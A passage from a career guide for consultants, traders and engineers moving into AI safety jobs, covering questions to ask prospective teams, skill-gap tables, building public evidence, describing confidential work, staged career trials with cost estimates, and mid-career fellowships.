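If a junior engineer who is on call approves an agent's change without understanding it and the service fails, they will have to work out why, and will probably read the next change more carefully. Engineers who only build prototypes may never learn that lesson. The hiring plans slightly favour the optimistic reading for technology companies, and it is most convincing for teams that run production systems and let juniors help design them. There is much less evidence about what those juniors learn than about what consultants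 learn.

### What to ask a prospective team

Some employers have changed how juniors work so that they still learn. Goel and colleagues report that juniors at Shell must define the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they use AI to improve it. In early results, these juniors reportedly ask better questions and learn to work independently sooner. At CNIL, France's data protection authority, managers assess whether staff can challenge AI output. But only one in ten companies in the BCG survey had a company-wide strategy or targeted programme to prevent skill loss, so candidates should ask what the particular team they would join does to prevent it.

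| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did your newest junior do last week, and what did you correct? | The manager remembers a specific correction | "They check what the AI produces" |
| Do juniors write down their own answer before they ask the AI? | Yes, and someone compares the two | Nobody has thought about it |
| When did a first-year last present to a client, or write a design that the team used? | A recent example | "People get there quickly" |
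| Who found the AI's last serious mistake, and who heard about it? | The whole team discussed it | Nobody can remember one |
| How many juniors does each manager have, compared with two years ago? | Fewer, with more time for each | The same number, with more work to check |

A future trader could also ask how the firm keeps count of the rules a junior has tested. A future engineer could ask whether a senior engineer reviews an agent's code after a junior approves it, and when juniors go on call.

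It helps to ask someone who joined the team a year ago the same questions, without the manager in the room. If the junior's answers differ from the manager's, the junior's are probably closer to what a new hire will experience.

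## How can someone in one of these jobs make the experience count?

Someone who works at a consulting firm, trading firm or technology company should decide which AI safety job they want next, then look for assignments that let them practise the parts of it they can't yet do. Otherwise they'll mostly get better at whatever their employer rewards, and they may already be good enough at that.

### Making a gap list

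Someone in one of these jobs can start with three advertisements for the same kind of AI safety job at organisations of similar size. They can list each duty that appears in at least two of them, then mark whether they practise it in their present job. "Yes" should mean that they have done it several times and can name someone who saw them do it, so watching a partner do it doesn't count. Next to each gap, they can write one assignment that would fill it.

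The best assignments involve managing people, owning a result or building something from nothing. Owning a result means staying until it's clear whether the work succeeded, and having to fix it if it didn't.

Suppose a consultant with three years' experience wants to run operations at a 30-person nonprofit.

| Duty | Practised now? | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a vague problem into a plan | Yes | Nothing more |
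| Manage people | Partly, for a few months at a time | Formal responsibility for two juniors for a year, including their reviews |
| Hire staff | Partly, as an interviewer | Running the office's intern hiring, from writing the criteria to checking how the interns did |
| Keep a system working | No | Taking over the onboarding process for a year |
| Look after a budget | No | Serving as treasurer of a small charity |
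| Make decisions that need context | No | Part-time work for an AI safety group |

Onboarding is the least glamorous item but may teach the most, because the consultant could redesign it in a month and spend the rest of the year finding out which parts colleagues ignore. A long secondment to run something at a client would be even better, if the firm offers one. Another strategy project would add little, even with a famous client.

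The list is different for a quant with two years at a trading firm who wants to lead a small team that tests AI models for deception.

| Duty | Practised now? | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a real effect from luck | Yes | Nothing more |
| Choose which questions to study | Partly, within someone else's strategy | Proposing a new research area, with written reasons that would make them drop it |
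| Run experiments on language models | Perhaps not | Repeating a published safety experiment at home on a model with downloadable weights |
| Explain methods to outsiders | No, because the work is secret | Publishing that experiment with its code |
| Build tools that others rely on | Partly | Building a data-checking tool for several desks and supporting it for a year |
| Manage researchers | No | Supervising an intern's project from the first question to the final result |

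Supervising an intern's summer project gives only a little management experience. A quant whose firm won't give them anyone to manage for years might do better to take an individual research job in AI safety first and learn to manage there.

A final example is an infrastructure engineer who has spent six years at a large technology company and wants to lead a lab's safety monitoring team.

| Duty | Practised now? | What to look for |
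| --- | --- | --- |
| Release changes safely and handle outages | Yes | Nothing more |
| Defend against people who adapt | No | Six months with the fraud or abuse team |
| Notice when a monitor fails silently | Partly | Sending known bad cases through a live system every day and owning the catch rate |
| Turn a researcher's prototype into a service | No | Taking one prototype to launch and running it for a year afterwards |
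| Build a service from nothing | Partly, with company tools | Starting a small one on a public cloud platform |
| Manage engineers | Partly, as a mentor | Leading a team of three for a year |

Some of this work may do little to help an engineer get promoted, as Michael Lynch found at Google. The engineer should ask their manager beforehand how it will count, and may have to accept a slower promotion.

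Nobody can fill every gap at once. In the earlier invented scoring of a consultant who becomes a chief of staff, three more points for context would add 0.9 to the total, while three more for managing people would add 0.6. Reading about AI risk builds context and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. But management experience takes longer to gain, so it makes sense to ask for an assignment managing people now and read in the meantime.

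### Evidence that an outsider can check

Researchers can show employers their papers, but managers and operators, as 80,000 Hours points out, have few outputs that demonstrate their judgement. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance applicants who have written about AI safety online.

A consultant could publish an analysis of how one kind of AI safety organisation might double its staff, give a probability for each main claim, and check a year later which claims were wrong. Readers who don't know consulting job titles could still judge the reasoning. The analysis should also include information the consultant had to go and find, perhaps by interviewing people in the evenings, since a fluent summary no longer proves much. For example, *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes how Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the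 field about their difficulties, wrote a curriculum based on their answers and began piloting workshops.

People who feel too inexperienced to publish under their own name can use a pseudonym or attach a private writing sample to an application, but they will get less feedback and meet fewer people that way.

Contract work lets an employer see how someone works before offering them a job, and gives the contractor someone who can give them a reference. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that employers and applicants underuse it, though a first contract can be hard to find. Offering something small and specific helps, such as cutting the time a nonprofit spends marking work tests. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of people who benefited from starting small, though nobody has counted the side projects that didn't lead to a job. Aaron Gertler's first role was helping to run an event, which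 led to a referral for a full-time job. 80,000 Hours hired Luca after he built a talent database as a side project.

A working tool is good evidence if other people use it. An engineer could release a program that checks daily whether a safety classifier still catches known harmful requests. Since an AI agent may have written most of the code, an employer could learn more from how the engineer handled bug reports than from the code itself.

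Applicants then have to explain why their experience matters to AI safety. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals in Berkeley, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort in September 2026. Jacob Brinton, one of the organisers, writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that they decided to interview nearly everyone who clearly explained the field's priorities, and that most of the unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed them. The organisers disliked answers that repeated the CV when the question was about strengths. Sacrifices that showed commitment helped, such as organising a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study.

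Brinton says that applications written by AI consistently did worse, although reviewers can only count the ones they recognise as AI-written. These are one organiser's impressions of applications for a workshop, and employers may judge applications differently.

### Describing confidential work

Consultants, traders and engineers often can't discuss their best work. They can usually still describe their own part in it. Compare two invented lines from a CV:

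- "Showed that Northbank's plan to close 40 branches would lose $12 million a year."
- "Led two analysts on a four-month project for a large bank. Found an error in the main forecast and told the client before its board met."

The longer version reveals more about the applicant, even though it leaves out the client's name, its plan and the amount of money. An interviewer can ask how the applicant found the error, what they would do differently and who didn't want to hear about it.

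Before using a description like this, the applicant should ask whether a competitor or journalist could identify the client from it or learn anything useful. Removing the client's name may not be enough if only one bank closed branches that year. Traders have to be especially careful, because even "this signal stopped working in Japan" could save a rival months of research. To demonstrate the method without using anything from the firm, a quant could download public price data, test 20 trading rules and show how the best one fails on data held back from the tests.

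The employment contract and the employer's compliance staff determine what someone may disclose, and the duty of confidentiality usually continues after they leave. Nobody should take slides, code or client documents when they leave, or submit them as a writing sample, even privately. A former manager can often confirm the applicant's role, the size of the team and the dates. Some contracts also restrict outside work or give the employer rights over software that staff write at home, so staff should get written permission before accepting a side contract or releasing a tool.

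If an interviewer presses for confidential details, the applicant should politely refuse. A good employer will notice that they'd protect its secrets too.

### Testing the move in stages

The quant trader who left for AI safety in 2026 suggests spending about 30 hours becoming properly informed about the risks, perhaps 60 more on further tests such as a small project, and then 6 to 12 months trying the work seriously. At five hours a week, the first 90 hours take 18 weeks and don't require leaving a job.

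| Time | What to do | Reason to stop or change direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 hours | Take a course and talk to three people who do the job | The problem doesn't seem important, or the job sounds unpleasant |
| 60 hours | Do a small project that resembles the job and show it to someone in the field | They dislike the work, or the feedback is poor twice |
| 6–12 months | Try a fellowship, a contract or a leave of absence | No employer or funder wants them to continue by a date they set beforehand |

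Before starting, it helps to write down what would be a reason to stop. Otherwise, a disappointed applicant can keep changing the criteria to justify continuing.

Early tests save money because the long trial is expensive. Suppose 100 people each give up $50,000 in pay for a trial, and 30 of them succeed. Each success costs

100 × $50,000 / 30 = about $167,000

Now suppose that cheap early tests would have stopped half of the 70 others and none of the 30. Only 65 people start the trial, so each success costs

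65 × $50,000 / 30 = about $108,000

Someone who passes the early tests also has a 46% chance of success (30 out of 65), up from 30%.

The tests take each person 90 hours. Of the 100 people who take them, 35 save $50,000 each, an average of $17,500 per person. The tests are therefore worth doing unless an hour of free time is worth more than about $194. A highly paid trader might value their time at more than that, but would probably also lose more than $50,000 in a trial.

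Tests will sometimes stop the wrong people. If six of the 30 who would have succeeded also drop out, 59 people start the trial and 24 succeed, at a cost of about $123,000 per success. That is still cheaper than having no tests, but AI safety loses six good people. About 15% of the 41 people who failed the tests would have succeeded, so one bad result is a reason to try another project or role before giving up.

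The trader expects that people could return to their old job or something similar within a year. That may be true for a quant with a sabbatical, but a junior consultant whose firm is hiring fewer people should get the right to return in writing. Advisers at 80,000 Hours sometimes suggest an "impact sabbatical", which means accepting lower pay for a few years before going back to the private sector.

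### Programmes for people with experience

Fellowships can be a poor fit for mid-career people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that an established professional has to quit their job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something with no guaranteed job at the end. A commenter replied that this helps select committed people, but acknowledged that family obligations stop some committed people too. The programmes below differ a lot in how much people have to give up to take part.

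**Successif** suits people with at least five years' experience who don't yet know which job to aim for. Its advice is free and online. In Successif's *Challenges from career transitions*, it reports more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals, or about two each. These figures measure how much advice it gave, and can't show how many people changed jobs because of it. (Consultants can also get advice from Consultants for Impact.)

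**High Impact Professionals** runs a free six-week online course for experienced people who want a plan and a group to discuss it with. Participants do two to three hours of individual work a week, plus 90-minute group sessions. It has the best outcome data of these programmes. High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 97 of 569 participants in the first nine rounds (17%) had moved into high-impact careers. The figure covers all causes, including global health.

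The share was higher a few months earlier, at 79 of 359 (22%), according to High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program*, which advertised the July 2026 round. It may have fallen because the 210 people added since then had had little time to find a job, rather than because the course got worse. High Impact Professionals has also removed a few career changes from its count because they never happened, which is a reason to treat the newest numbers as provisional. People who sign up for a course like this are already thinking about leaving, so some of the 97 would have moved without it.

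**The Generator Residency** is a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists who want to build a project or work as someone's chief of staff. The charity Kairos runs it with Constellation, and the first cohort, in summer 2026, had 27 people. BlueDot Impact describes it as a programme for early-career people, so it would suit a second-year analyst better than a partner. It offered $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. An analyst on $120,000 a year would give up $30,000 in pay and receive $18,000, so it is a fairly cheap trial. There are no figures yet on residents' later jobs, but two of their projects had become programmes by November, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

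**The Anthropic Residency** is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI research. Anthropic doesn't require a machine-learning background, and gives each resident a mentor, computing power and time to study. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which works out to about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Some residents can work remotely, especially on shorter placements.

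Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so it will be a while before anyone knows how the residents do. Competition may be severe. Anthropic modelled the residency on its existing fellowship, which accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to an estimate cited by Larkin.

**M3** also came out of the Generator Residency. Larkin lists it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, while the residents call it a "mentorless matching platform for AI security" in their summary. So it would probably suit someone who already works in security and can choose and run a project without supervision. Applicants should confirm the pay, length and weekly hours with M3 before arranging time off.

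For anyone whose gap list points towards starting something, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a year's salary and about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) lists typical salaries of £70,000 to £113,500 in London and $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. GovAI reviews applications as they arrive and takes no stake in what people build. A founder can also finish the year by deciding not to launch, provided the decision is deliberate.
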